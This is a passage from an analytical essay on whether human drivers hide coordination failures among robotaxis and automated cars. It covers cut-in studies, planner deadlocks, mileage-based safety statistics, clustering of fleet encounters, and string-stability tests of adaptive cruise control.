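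Overall, recent crash data give little support to the idea that robotaxis brake so strangely that people keep running into them. The data give less information about masking, because there is no crash to count when a human driver successfully covers for a robotaxi's odd behaviour. For example, if a robotaxi stops for a plastic bag and the driver behind brakes in time, the stop doesn't appear in the crash data.

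### How people drive near automated cars

Researchers have to look for masking in ordinary driving. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 short recordings that Waymo's cars made of surrounding traffic. A program searched them for cut-ins, in which a human driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars in the same scenes.

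Drivers cutting in accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven car. Much of that difference remained when the researchers compared only vehicles moving at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, or may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that it brakes reliably. Waymo's cars also keep larger gaps, and the researchers say their data can't rule out that this makes closer cut-ins possible.

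The shorter gaps were not the most dangerous ones. Cut-ins at under 5 metres were less common ahead of a Waymo, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent. In more than nine out of ten cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the gap was not closing when the other vehicle moved in.

The study shows that people treat automated cars differently, but it could not have caught much masking of stalls. Each recording lasts 9.1 seconds, while the car in Brown's video stood beside the family for 11. The researchers also kept only recordings in which the Waymo drove at 5 metres per second or faster for at least five seconds. Their data came from a dataset that Waymo released in 2021, and WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a change in driving style since then, including an illegal U-turn for which police in San Bruno pulled a Waymo over. If the cars have become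 less deferential, people may now make different allowances for them, or none.

Human drivers who cut in can also hide the effect of self-driving cars leaving long gaps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, following another car. It passed with no collisions in 120 runs, but its median headway, the time between the leading car passing a point and the follower reaching it, was 8.5 seconds. In ordinary traffic, human drivers would move into the gaps, and the lane would look reasonably full. If every car ran Autoware, the gaps would stay open and the lane could carry only about 420 cars an hour, against 1,800 at a two-second headway.

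### A planner that counts on a response

Some driving software is designed to rely on human cooperation. Older planners predicted what a person would do and planned the car's path around that. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues pointed out that people also react to the car, and built a planner that accounts for their reactions.

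For each plan r that the car might follow over the next moments, the planner computes the human's best reply h(r), the action that maximises a reward function H(r, h). The researchers estimated H from recorded human driving, and it rewards things like keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding collisions. The planner then chooses the r that maximises the car's own reward, R(r, h(r)). In simulation, this produced behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. The car merged ahead of a human driver because the planner predicted that the driver would slow down, and at a junction the car edged backwards to get the human to go first.

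*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a similar planner. The simulated car brakes in front of a driver who wants to go faster, and the driver changes lanes. The manoeuvre depends on the driver's impatience. A following robotaxi programmed to keep its distance would slow down instead of changing lanes.

A small game shows what can happen when two such planners meet at the narrow gap between parked cars. Each car can go or wait, and the table gives the seconds lost by car A, then car B. If both go, they meet in the middle and have to settle which one reverses. If both wait, they lose ten seconds before either can try again.

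| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 30, 30 | 0, 4 |
| **A waits** | 4, 0 | 10, 10 |

Suppose car A's planner treats car B as a human driver who will respond to what A does. It predicts that if A goes, B will wait, because B would lose 4 seconds by waiting and 30 by going. A would then lose no time. If A waits, the planner predicts that B will go and A will lose 4 seconds, so it chooses to go. This works when a person is driving B. But if B has the same planner, it makes the same calculation about A, so both cars go and each loses 30 seconds instead of the predicted zero.

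A more cautious version of the calculation allows for a chance q that the human driver isn't paying attention and drives on. Going now loses 30q seconds on average and waiting still loses 4, so the car goes only if q is below 4/30, or about 13 percent. If an engineer sets q to 20 percent, the car waits. When two of these cars meet, both wait, each predicting that the other will take the gap, and after ten seconds they repeat the calculation.

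Either setting works well with a human driver. At 5 percent the robotaxi goes and the person waits, and at 20 percent the robotaxi waits and the person goes. Both versions would pass a test among human drivers, although each fails when it meets a copy of itself. Planners that ignore the car's influence on other drivers can fail too. According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), the simplest of these assume that a person will keep driving at their current speed. If two cars assume this about each other, both will stop short of the gap.

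Real cars are less likely to get trapped this way. Planners recompute many times a second, so two cars that both advanced would normally detect the conflict and brake before they met. One car usually arrives slightly earlier or has a better view, which may be enough to break the tie. Once engineers know that a tie-breaking rule is needed, they can easily add one, such as priority for the car going uphill or a random wait. Robotaxi companies don't publish enough about their planners for outsiders to judge how closely they resemble this one. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes three Waymos blocking one another, which shows that such stand-offs can happen but not that the cars' planners worked this way.

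### Safety drivers and remote staff

A safety driver can end a stand-off before anyone learns how long it would have lasted. The log records the takeover, so this kind of masking is less complete than a van driver's, but someone still has to reconstruct what the car would have done next. Crash data leave out takeovers that prevent a crash. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash against the automation if a safety driver had grabbed the wheel just beforehand to try to avoid it, but their crash counts could not include the cases where the driver succeeded.

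Remote staff can hide a failure between two robotaxis even when no human driver is nearby. One car asks for help, someone confirms that the way is clear, and the car moves. In his post for Stanford CIS, Smith writes that he doesn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits for such help. This matters because the cars' behaviour during the wait shows how they would cope if no answer came.

These layers weaken for different reasons. Human drivers provide less cover as the automated share of traffic rises, because there are fewer of them. Remote staff provide less when they get more requests than they can handle. A company's cars could therefore meet each other often and the company could still see few deadlocks, as long as remote staff resolved them quickly.

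### Human traffic as the harder test

Human drivers may well make the test harder. A car that can cope with people who run red lights and misjudge gaps should cope easily with other robotaxis. Some people also provoke the cars on purpose, which other robotaxis are unlikely to do. One of Nordhoff's interviewees stepped off the kerb at the last second to make the cars stop, and another cycled slower and slower ahead of a Cruise robotaxi until it stopped.

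Some failures would disappear along with human drivers, including the misread wave, the unanswered glance and the cut-in by someone who expects the robotaxi to yield. Brown himself, quoted in Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*, tied the need for social skill to the period before all vehicles are automated. Cars from one company could also send each other their plans by radio, which would immediately resolve the problem at the narrow gap. Pedestrians and cyclists would remain, so the family at the kerb would still have had a problem.

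I find this case convincing for collisions, because avoiding a reckless driver takes faster and better reactions than avoiding a predictable robotaxi. It's much less convincing for stalls. An aggressive driver goes first at a junction, which clears the way for the self-driving car. Human drivers can therefore make stalls less likely in the same test where they make collisions harder to avoid.

### Telling the two effects apart

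The cleanest measurement would compare how long it takes to clear the same narrow gaps and junctions when two human drivers meet, when a human meets a robotaxi, and when two robotaxis meet. Researchers would have to match the meetings by place, time of day and order of arrival. Meetings between two robotaxis will take longest if human drivers are mostly covering for the robotaxis' odd behaviour, while mixed meetings will take longest if human behaviour is the main difficulty. One ten-minute deadlock among a thousand quick passes adds only 0.6 seconds to the mean, so the share of meetings still unresolved after, say, 20 seconds matters more than the average.

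Recording who gave way when robotaxis met human drivers would help. If human drivers often wait for a hesitant robotaxi that should have yielded, or go first when the robotaxi had priority, they are accommodating it. The cut-in study already compares how human drivers behave towards Waymos and towards other cars in the same scenes, and a similar method could work for waiting, with longer recordings.

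An encounter between two robotaxis should count as unresolved from the moment either car requests help from staff or a safety driver takes over, even if the car moves off two seconds later. Otherwise, prompt help from staff would make the cars look good at resolving encounters on their own.

Engineers could get an earlier estimate by replaying logged encounters in simulation, with a second copy of the driving software in place of the human driver. If 1,000 encounters passed without a jam on the street but 40 of them jam in the replay, the human drivers in those 40 may have covered for the software's odd behaviour. Engineers would need to repeat the replays with slightly different sensor delays and starting positions to weed out jams that are artefacts of the simulation.

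One measurement won't permanently settle whether human drivers cover for odd behaviour, because people adapt. A driver who meets one hesitant robotaxi a week may wait for it politely, but a driver who meets ten on the way to work may start pushing past them or take another road. Driving-simulator studies of people near automated vehicles typically compare traffic with and without them and seldom vary the automated share, according to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026).

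## How often a road test meets groups of automated cars

A failure that needs four robotaxis at one junction can't appear in a test until four robotaxis meet there, whether or not human drivers compensate for odd behaviour. The number of miles driven in tests is a poor guide to how often that happens.

### What clean miles can establish

The best-known calculation of how far test cars must drive comes from the RAND Corporation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how many miles without a failure would show that a car's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of finishing that mile without one. The chance of n clean miles in a row is then R^n, and the confidence C that those miles provide is:

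C = 1 − R^n, or equivalently n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have no higher death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Reported injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries. As a rule of thumb, when failures are rare, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

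Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a minimum, because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. Showing that automated cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, which is close to 275 million, but that total includes every mile, and the 275 million must be driven without a death.

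The formula uses a single value of R for every mile, including those after the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) says this requires an unchanging vehicle in "statistically unchanging conditions". A growing fleet can't meet that requirement for interaction failures, because each added car changes the traffic that the others drive in.

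### The exposure rule

If a share p of vehicles is automated and vehicles mix at random, each vehicle that an automated car meets is automated with probability p. When k vehicles meet, including that car, the chance that the other k − 1 are all automated is p^(k−1).

The table applies this rule to one million encounters of each size. The shares are illustrative, not measurements from any city.

| Automated share | All-automated, two vehicles | All-automated, three vehicles | All-automated, four vehicles |
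|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |

A test at a 1 percent share would include one meeting of four robotaxis. A test with the same number of encounters at a 20 percent share would include 8,000 such meetings, even though the robotaxis may have driven the same number of miles in both tests.

As the two-vehicle column shows, a road test includes far more pairs of automated cars than groups of four. A stand-off between parked cars needs only two robotaxis, and even at a 1 percent share the test includes 10,000 such pairs. A test with a small fleet can therefore reveal many failures that involve pairs, but almost nothing about groups of four.

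Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, cited RAND's estimate that 100 cars would need more than 12 years to drive the required miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. The two tests are equivalent for a failure that one car can have alone. But if both fleets drove in the same city and mixed at random, the larger one would have 100 times the automated share. By the rule above, it would have a million times as many meetings of four robotaxis over the same total distance. Kalra's description of widespread deployment as the true test is almost literally correct for interaction failures.

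Miles from a fleet's early years provide the least evidence about groups of automated cars. According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose about 190-fold, from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. If the service area and the human traffic had stayed the same, a four-vehicle encounter involving a Waymo car would have been nearly seven million times as likely to be all-automated in 2024 as in 2022. The actual increase must be smaller, because a service that covers more streets spreads its cars more thinly.

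### Clustering

Robotaxis cluster because they charge at the same depots, wait outside the same stations and often take the same roads. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) mapped 21.9 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. These miles were more concentrated than human driving in commercial areas and on the routes between dense districts.

Even modest clustering makes all-automated encounters much more common. Suppose automated cars make up 1 percent of a city's traffic, but 5 percent of the robotaxis' encounters happen in places where the local share is 30 percent. Out of one million encounters between a robotaxi and three other vehicles, 50,000 take place there, and 50,000 × 0.3³ = 1,350 of them are all-automated. The other 950,000 add about one more. This is consistent with a 1 percent citywide share because the places with the 30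 percent share need to hold only about one six-hundredth of the city's traffic.

Using the average share would underestimate the number of all-automated meetings. In the example, the local share averages 2.4 percent across all the robotaxis' encounters, and cubing that average gives 14 such meetings instead of 1,350.

If none of the 1,350 meetings ends in a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/1,350, or 0.22 percent. At a 20 percent share, 8,000 of every million encounters are all-automated meetings, so there could still be up to about 18 failures per million encounters. Without clustering, the test would have included only one meeting of four robotaxis. If that meeting ended without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 95 percent, or 7,600 failures per million encounters.

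This clustering is the best argument that road tests are enough. To show that failures occur at most once per million encounters when 20 percent of cars are automated, a road test would need 24,000 all-automated encounters without a failure. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 had 100 four-vehicle encounters a day, which is a guess, the fleet would reach that number in about six months with clustering, but would need more than 650 years with random mixing.

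The result depends heavily on the local share of automated cars. If the share in the crowded places were 10 percent instead of 30, the test would include only 50 all-automated meetings. Even if the test recorded no failures, there could still be more than 450 failures per million encounters where 20 percent of cars are automated.

Engineers also have to avoid counting the same meeting more than once. When four cars from one fleet meet, each car logs the meeting, so it appears four times. If all the robotaxis in the example belong to one company, its 1,350 log entries describe only about 340 separate meetings. The upper limit then rises to about 0.9 percent, or roughly 70 failures per million, and the time needed grows from six months to two years.

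### Depots are not junctions

Meetings between automated cars at a depot are the easiest to collect and probably the least informative. The cars move slowly on private ground, with staff nearby and little or no crossing traffic. These meetings can show whether robotaxis queue sensibly for a charger, but not whether four of them can sort out priority at a four-way stop.

If 1,200 of the 1,350 meetings took place in depots, only 150 took place at public junctions. If none of those 150 involved a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2 percent, which would allow about 160 failures per million encounters at a 20 percent share. Removing duplicates would raise both limits.

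Another problem is that the 3/n rule assumes meetings are independent trials, while a fleet that passes through one depot gate every night repeats nearly the same trial. If the software handles that gate well, it will succeed there hundreds of times, but engineers will have learned mostly about that gate.

Depots also tend to gather one company's cars, and a private depot provides no practice for encounters that mix cars from different companies. If two companies each have a 10 percent share of a city's traffic, then 8,000 of every million four-vehicle encounters involving a given robotaxi are all-automated. In 1,000 of these, all four cars belong to the same company, and the other 7,000 include cars from both.

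Busy pick-up points and popular routes provide better evidence because they are on public streets with junctions, pedestrians and other companies' cars. A robotaxi company can learn a lot from cars queuing outside a stadium, particularly about kerb space and turning round in narrow streets. Those lessons apply to an ordinary junction only as far as the cars face the same decisions there, and counting how often automated cars meet doesn't show whether they do.

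### What companies publish

A search found no published counts of how often robotaxis meet one another, and no figures for their share of traffic on particular streets. The numbers in the clustering example are therefore guesses, and outsiders have no good way to replace them with measurements.

Waymo publishes its mileage by city, including 53.5 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 68.6 million in Phoenix through December 2025, but mileage doesn't show how often its cars met one another.

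Waymo could probably count meetings between its own cars from data it already collects. Chen and colleagues mention that the company records its vehicles' latitude and longitude, so a program could look for moments when several were within, say, 30 metres of the same junction. Meetings with other companies' cars would be harder to count, because Waymo would have to recognise those cars in its own sensor recordings or exchange data with its rivals.

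Such a count could start from the method in "Dynamic Benchmarks." Chen and colleagues divide a city into cells, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight the cells by how much Waymo drives there. In San Francisco, this raised the human benchmark by 10 to 47 percent, depending on crash severity. Someone studying groups of robotaxis could weight the cells by encounters instead of miles.

The cells would have to be smaller, though. They average about 1.27 square kilometres because police records give imprecise crash locations and traffic counts are missing for small roads. Averaging over an area that large would hide a crowded pick-up street among the quiet streets around it. Vehicle position data doesn't have these limitations, so a company could count its own cars at each junction.

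A road test could also count the groups of automated cars it meets hour by hour. If human traffic falls faster than demand for robotaxis after midnight, the automated share of traffic will peak at night. Waymo (2026) already compares its cars with human drivers by location, day and time, so it has much of the data needed to check this.

More miles of the same kind would not fill this gap. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that additional data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observation relates to the claim. Another 100 million miles on roads where few cars are automated would make estimates of crash rates more precise but leave the rate of four-car deadlocks almost as uncertain.

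### Carrying evidence into new conditions

Statisticians have studied the related problem of how much evidence a clean record in one setting provides about another. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state a few beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable prior probabilities that fit those beliefs, so the conclusion doesn't depend on convenient assumptions.

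In one example, assessors are 90 percent confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. They need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out only 10 percent confident, they need 476 million miles.

The company then moves its cars from city A, where it has driven those 69 million clean miles, to city B. How many more it needs there depends on the assessors' confidence that B is no more dangerous than A:

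| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt raises the required mileage by 19 million miles. With 80 percent confidence, the company needs more clean miles in B than it needed in A, despite its good record. This is partly because the assessors had a strong initial belief about A but have only a weaker one about B.

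A good record in A can even lower confidence in B. In the least favourable case, the assessors' doubt falls entirely on the possibility that A is almost perfectly safe while B only just reaches the limit. A very large number of clean miles in A eventually makes that possibility look more likely, because it fits the record so well. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, if assessors are 80 percent confident that B is no worse than A, miles in A alone can never raise their confidence in B above about 78 percent.

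The two cities could also be the same streets with two different shares of automated cars. If human drivers mask the automated cars' odd behaviour where that share is low, engineers should expect a long clean record there whether or not the cars can cope with one another.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change from winter to summer. In its numerical example, difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

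The arguments in both papers depend on having some reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. For crashes, one might defend that belief by citing Waymo's comparison with human drivers. For deadlocks among four robotaxis, the belief is very hard to defend, because the exposure rule gives 8,000 times as many opportunities at a 20 percent share as at 1 percent. A better tie-breaking rule in the software could offset that increase, but showing that it does would require tests of that rule.

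Insurers have a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new market. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses a measure of similarity between operating conditions, and treats Miami as a prospective city instead of pooling it with four cities where Waymo's record is more complete. For fleet failures, such a measure would have to include the share of local traffic that is automated. Otherwise, two cities with the same weather and road layout would count as similar even if one had ten times as many robotaxis per street.

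*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a fleet that grows in steps can drive before the risk of a mishap passes an agreed limit, and how each period without a mishap extends that distance. Its basic model assumes that mishaps are independent and equally likely on every trip or mile. This assumption does not hold for interaction failures whenever the company adds cars to the same streets.

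If a small fleet doubles in size and cars mix at random, each automated car becomes eight times as likely to find itself in an all-automated group of four. There are also twice as many automated cars, so such meetings become 16 times as common. If the fleet doubles after a month without failures, the 3/n rule applied to miles would allow up to six failures in the next month, because the fleet drives twice as far. Applied to meetings, the rule would allow up to 48.

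To apply the rule to meetings, engineers need logs that identify each meeting. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. It shows that records which don't distinguish the two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. A log that records a mile without incident but not how many nearby vehicles were automated lacks detail in much the same way, although the study doesn't involve groups of cars. For each encounter, a useful log would give the number of automated vehicles, their companies and software versions, and the type of place.

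## What happens when automated cars follow one another

Researchers can easily test for one failure that arises when automated cars interact. They put several of the cars in a single lane, have the front car slow down a little, and measure how much the last car slows. Repeated, these experiments are the clearest physical test of whether cars that drive well alone drive badly together.

The cars in these experiments had adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance feature that holds a chosen speed on an empty road and a chosen gap behind another car. They were not self-driving, because the driver has to supervise ACC and remains responsible. The experiments are therefore evidence about robotaxis only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close, because a robotaxi also has to measure the movements of the car ahead and responds after some delay.

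An adaptive cruise control (ACC) system measures the distance and relative speed of the car in front with radar or a laser sensor, then adjusts the throttle and brakes. Most systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. At 25 metres per second, a gap of 1.1 seconds is about 28 metres. The relevant international standard recommends time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to the review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025).

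### String stability

When a car slows briefly and recovers, the car behind slows too. The gain is the size of the follower's speed change divided by the size of the leader's. A line of cars is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, whether the speed ahead rises and falls over a few seconds or over a minute or more. If the gain exceeds 1 at some frequency, each car passes on a larger disturbance at that frequency than it received.

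Suppose the gain is 1.15 and the first car slows by 2 metres per second. The first follower slows by 2.3, which a passenger would hardly notice, but the tenth slows by about 8. If every second follower instead has a human driver with a gain of 0.8, each pair of followers multiplies the dip by 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, so it fades as it passes down the line.

| Follower | Dip if all followers are automated (m/s) | Dip if every second follower is human (m/s) |
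|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 4th | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 6th | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 8th | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 10th | 8.1 | 1.3 |

The automated cars have the same fault in both lines, but the human followers in the second line hide it. With these numbers, a dip grows over a long line only if more than about 61 percent of the followers are automated. Trials with a smaller share would show dips shrinking on average, but five automated cars in a row would still double a dip before the next human driver began to shrink it.

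### Why a well-behaved car can amplify

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe an ACC system with a short equation for the follower's acceleration:

acceleration = k₁ · (s − η − T·v) + k₂ · (u − v)

The follower's speed is v, the speed of the car ahead is u, and the gap between them is s. T is the system's target time gap, and η is the gap it would leave at a standstill. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed.

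If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the follower settles at the right gap for any positive k₁, k₂ and T. Engineers call this local stability, and it is roughly what a passenger or a test driver in one car would judge. But suppose the speed ahead rises and falls regularly, at ω radians per second. The follower's speed then rises and falls at the same rate, with a gain G given by:

G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

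G stays at or below 1 for every ω only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. This is the general condition in Korbmacher and colleagues, applied to this equation. A locally stable car can easily fail to meet it.

For one full-size saloon on its shortest gap setting, Gunter and his co-authors estimated k₁ at 0.052, k₂ at 0.338 and T at 0.82 seconds. The sum is about 0.59. The formula gives a peak gain of 1.13, which occurs when the speed of the car ahead rises and falls about every 40 seconds. They also estimated a sensing delay of 0.95 seconds, which the simple equation leaves out. Including it raises the peak gain to about 1.28.

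A longer gap or a stronger response to speed differences would help, but longer gaps mean fewer cars per lane, and a stronger response can make the ride less comfortable. Korbmacher and his co-authors blame the instability of commercial systems on manufacturers who put smooth driving first and accept slow responses as a result.

### Four cars, with and without radio

In *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) drove four identical Infiniti M56 saloons in line on public roads. The first car repeatedly sped up from 25.5 to 29.5 metres per second and slowed down again, very gently at first and finally at about 1 metre per second squared.

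With one follower, the factory ACC did well. It mostly kept within 0.1 seconds of its 1.1-second gap, though it overshot the leader's speed slightly each time. With three followers, the overshoot grew from the second car to the third and again to the fourth. The ride in the fourth car was so uncomfortable that the researchers thought an ordinary driver would switch the system off. They considered the system more stable than some others on the market, and its designers had taken string stability seriously.

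They then tested the same four cars with the same pattern of speed changes, but added a radio link and a new controller. Each car received information from the cars ahead without waiting for its own sensors to detect a change. The followers reproduced the leader's speed changes without amplifying them, even though the gap was only 0.6 seconds. A closely spaced line can therefore avoid amplifying disturbances, but a follower that relies on a delayed view of one car is likely to amplify them.

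Milanés and Shladover used the measured responses to simulate longer lines of cars. When the leader of five ACC cars slowed from 30 to 26 metres per second, the last car slowed to 20. The researchers expected the tenth car in such a line to stop completely. In another run, seven radio-linked cars followed two with ordinary ACC. The ACC cars amplified the leader's speed changes, and the radio-linked cars reduced them. Automated cars that reduce speed changes can therefore hide the fault, just as human drivers can.

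### Seven models, one long line

To find out whether the problem was common, Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They chose models that were widely available in the United States. In each test, one car followed another that changed speed on a schedule, and the researchers fitted their equation, with the delay, to the follower's response. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

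The researchers then checked the result on the road with seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled lead car. Once the line had settled at 50 mph, the leader slowed to 44. Each follower braked harder than the car ahead of it, until the last had slowed by 25 mph. At that lower speed its adaptive cruise control switched off, as designed, and the driver had to take over.

The fitted equations suggest that car models differ a lot. In simulations on the shortest following setting, lines of more than four of one mid-size SUV ended in a shutdown or a collision, while lines of 15 of a hybrid hatchback did not. The collisions might not happen on a real road, because the simulation had no emergency braking. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had earlier found that a string-unstable electric car could still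 damp some disturbances in lines of moderate size. So one run without trouble doesn't prove that a line is string stable, because the disturbance may have come at a frequency the cars can damp.

### The European tests

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of tests with cars from many manufacturers. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) describes three of these tests, which together covered 11 ACC systems. The systems took at least 1.6 to 2.6 seconds to respond to normal speed changes, no faster than an attentive person. Many earlier traffic simulations had assumed an instant response, which helps explain why they predicted that ACC would reduce jams.

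One test put five cars in line on Italian motorways. With adaptive cruise control on, the line amplified the leader's speed changes, but human drivers in the same line absorbed them. Makridis and colleagues suggest that people can see several cars ahead and respond early, while commercial systems detect one car ahead, or at most two. The test is direct evidence that human drivers can mask string instability, though it comes from a few drivers who knew they were in an experiment.

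*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest test, which used ten cars at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. On a circular track, a robotic lead car slowed from 30 or 40 km/h and then recovered. On the short gap setting, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. It stayed about the same size on the medium setting and shrank by almost half on the long one. The pattern was the same when the researchers changed the order of the cars, so it did not depend on one bad model.

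Gunter and colleagues' seven cars were all unstable at their long settings, but this does not necessarily contradict the European results. The European cars drove much more slowly, and their long setting could mean a gap of over 4 seconds, against about 2 seconds in the American tests. The two groups also used different criteria for stability, which can disagree because a fitted equation can fail at a frequency that a particular dip in speed hardly contains.

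On ZalaZONE's second track, the leader held a steady 30 km/h with no deliberate disturbance. Where the road turned uphill at the bottom of a slope, the leader's speed barely changed, but with short gaps between the cars, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Testing one car alone on the track would not have revealed this problem.

No cars crashed, although in several runs a driver or an automatic emergency brake intervened. Ciuffo and colleagues don't treat these interventions as proof of danger, since they may have been unnecessary. In one line of cars in the earlier tests, the shortest time to collision was 4 seconds, which is not risky by the usual standard. But the time shrank from car to car, so a longer line might have used up the margin.

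Other drivers make such lines hard to keep together on public roads. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane-centring almost 500 kilometres through the Netherlands in 2019, and other drivers kept cutting in. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars also became too unstable and risked collisions. The Italian tests used the shortest gap setting to discourage cut-ins. Human drivers therefore break up the lines that would reveal the fault, at least while automated cars are rare.

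### Human drivers make waves too

Instability in ACC systems would matter less if human driving were just as unstable. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive evenly spaced round a circular track. Korbmacher and colleagues recount that small fluctuations grew into a jam without any junction, lane closure or other obstacle.

That seems to conflict with the Italian drivers who absorbed disturbances. *NOVA* (2026), a preprint that derives an equation from recorded human driving, may reconcile the two. In its model, human drivers damp speed changes that repeat more often than about every 39 seconds and slightly amplify slower ones. If the speed change repeats every 90 seconds, each car amplifies it by 0.65 percent. That adds up to less than 3 percent over four followers, too little to notice in a five-car test, but 14 percent over 20, and on a ring the wave passes through the same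 cars repeatedly. The amplification in the American test was much larger, with 7 followers turning a 6 mph dip into one of 25 mph.

These numbers come from different disturbances, so they don't show that ACC is always worse than a human driver. Gunter and colleagues left the comparison with human drivers for later work and warned that commercial systems might still do better.

Automated cars can also damp waves if designed to. Stern and colleagues (2018) repeated the ring experiment with 21 cars, one of which could control its own speed. A wave formed while people controlled all the cars, and it soon disappeared when the automatic controller took over in that one car. The wave came back after the car returned to human control, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

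On a ring, the wave meets the controlled car on every lap, so the car can shrink it repeatedly, but on an open road the wave passes each controlled car only once. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) simulated a road where human drivers were string unstable, and found that about every fourth car had to be a well-designed automated one to offset them, compared with one in 21 in the ring experiment.

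In November 2022 researchers took 100 controlled cars onto the I-24 motorway near Nashville, at the time the largest such trial on an open road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) follows a Toyota RAV4 through the morning rush on 16 November. Roadside cameras tracked it and the surrounding traffic over about nine kilometres. In heavy traffic among human drivers, the car smoothed out a stop-and-go wave locally. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a second controller, trained by trial and error in simulation, also improved traffic flow, but they don't say by how much. An effect near one car is weaker evidence than a measured effect of the whole fleet.

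The ring and Nashville experiments show that automation doesn't inherently make traffic unstable. They are weak evidence about cars on sale, because the controllers tested were designed specifically to smooth traffic. A manufacturer has little reason to design its cars that way, since most of the benefit goes to drivers further back. Ciuffo and colleagues note that regulators don't usually consider effects on traffic when they approve a vehicle, and recommend requiring string stability for ACC and future automated cars.

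### From cruise control to robotaxis

A search found no published experiment with a line of robotaxis or other fully self-driving cars, so it is uncertain how far the ACC results apply to such cars.

Robotaxis may do better, because they have more sensors than an ordinary car and their software can plan around several vehicles at once. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that an ACC system that monitors two vehicles ahead can be string stable in a wide range of conditions without a radio link. A robotaxi company also controls its whole fleet, so it could fit radio links without waiting for the rest of the industry.

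A fleet of identical cars has a disadvantage, though, because every car's gain peaks at the same frequency and no car in the line offsets the others. In a line of different models, one car may damp the frequency at which the gain of the car ahead peaks. Identical cars also share any tendency to brake for shadows or plastic bags, which would start more disturbances.

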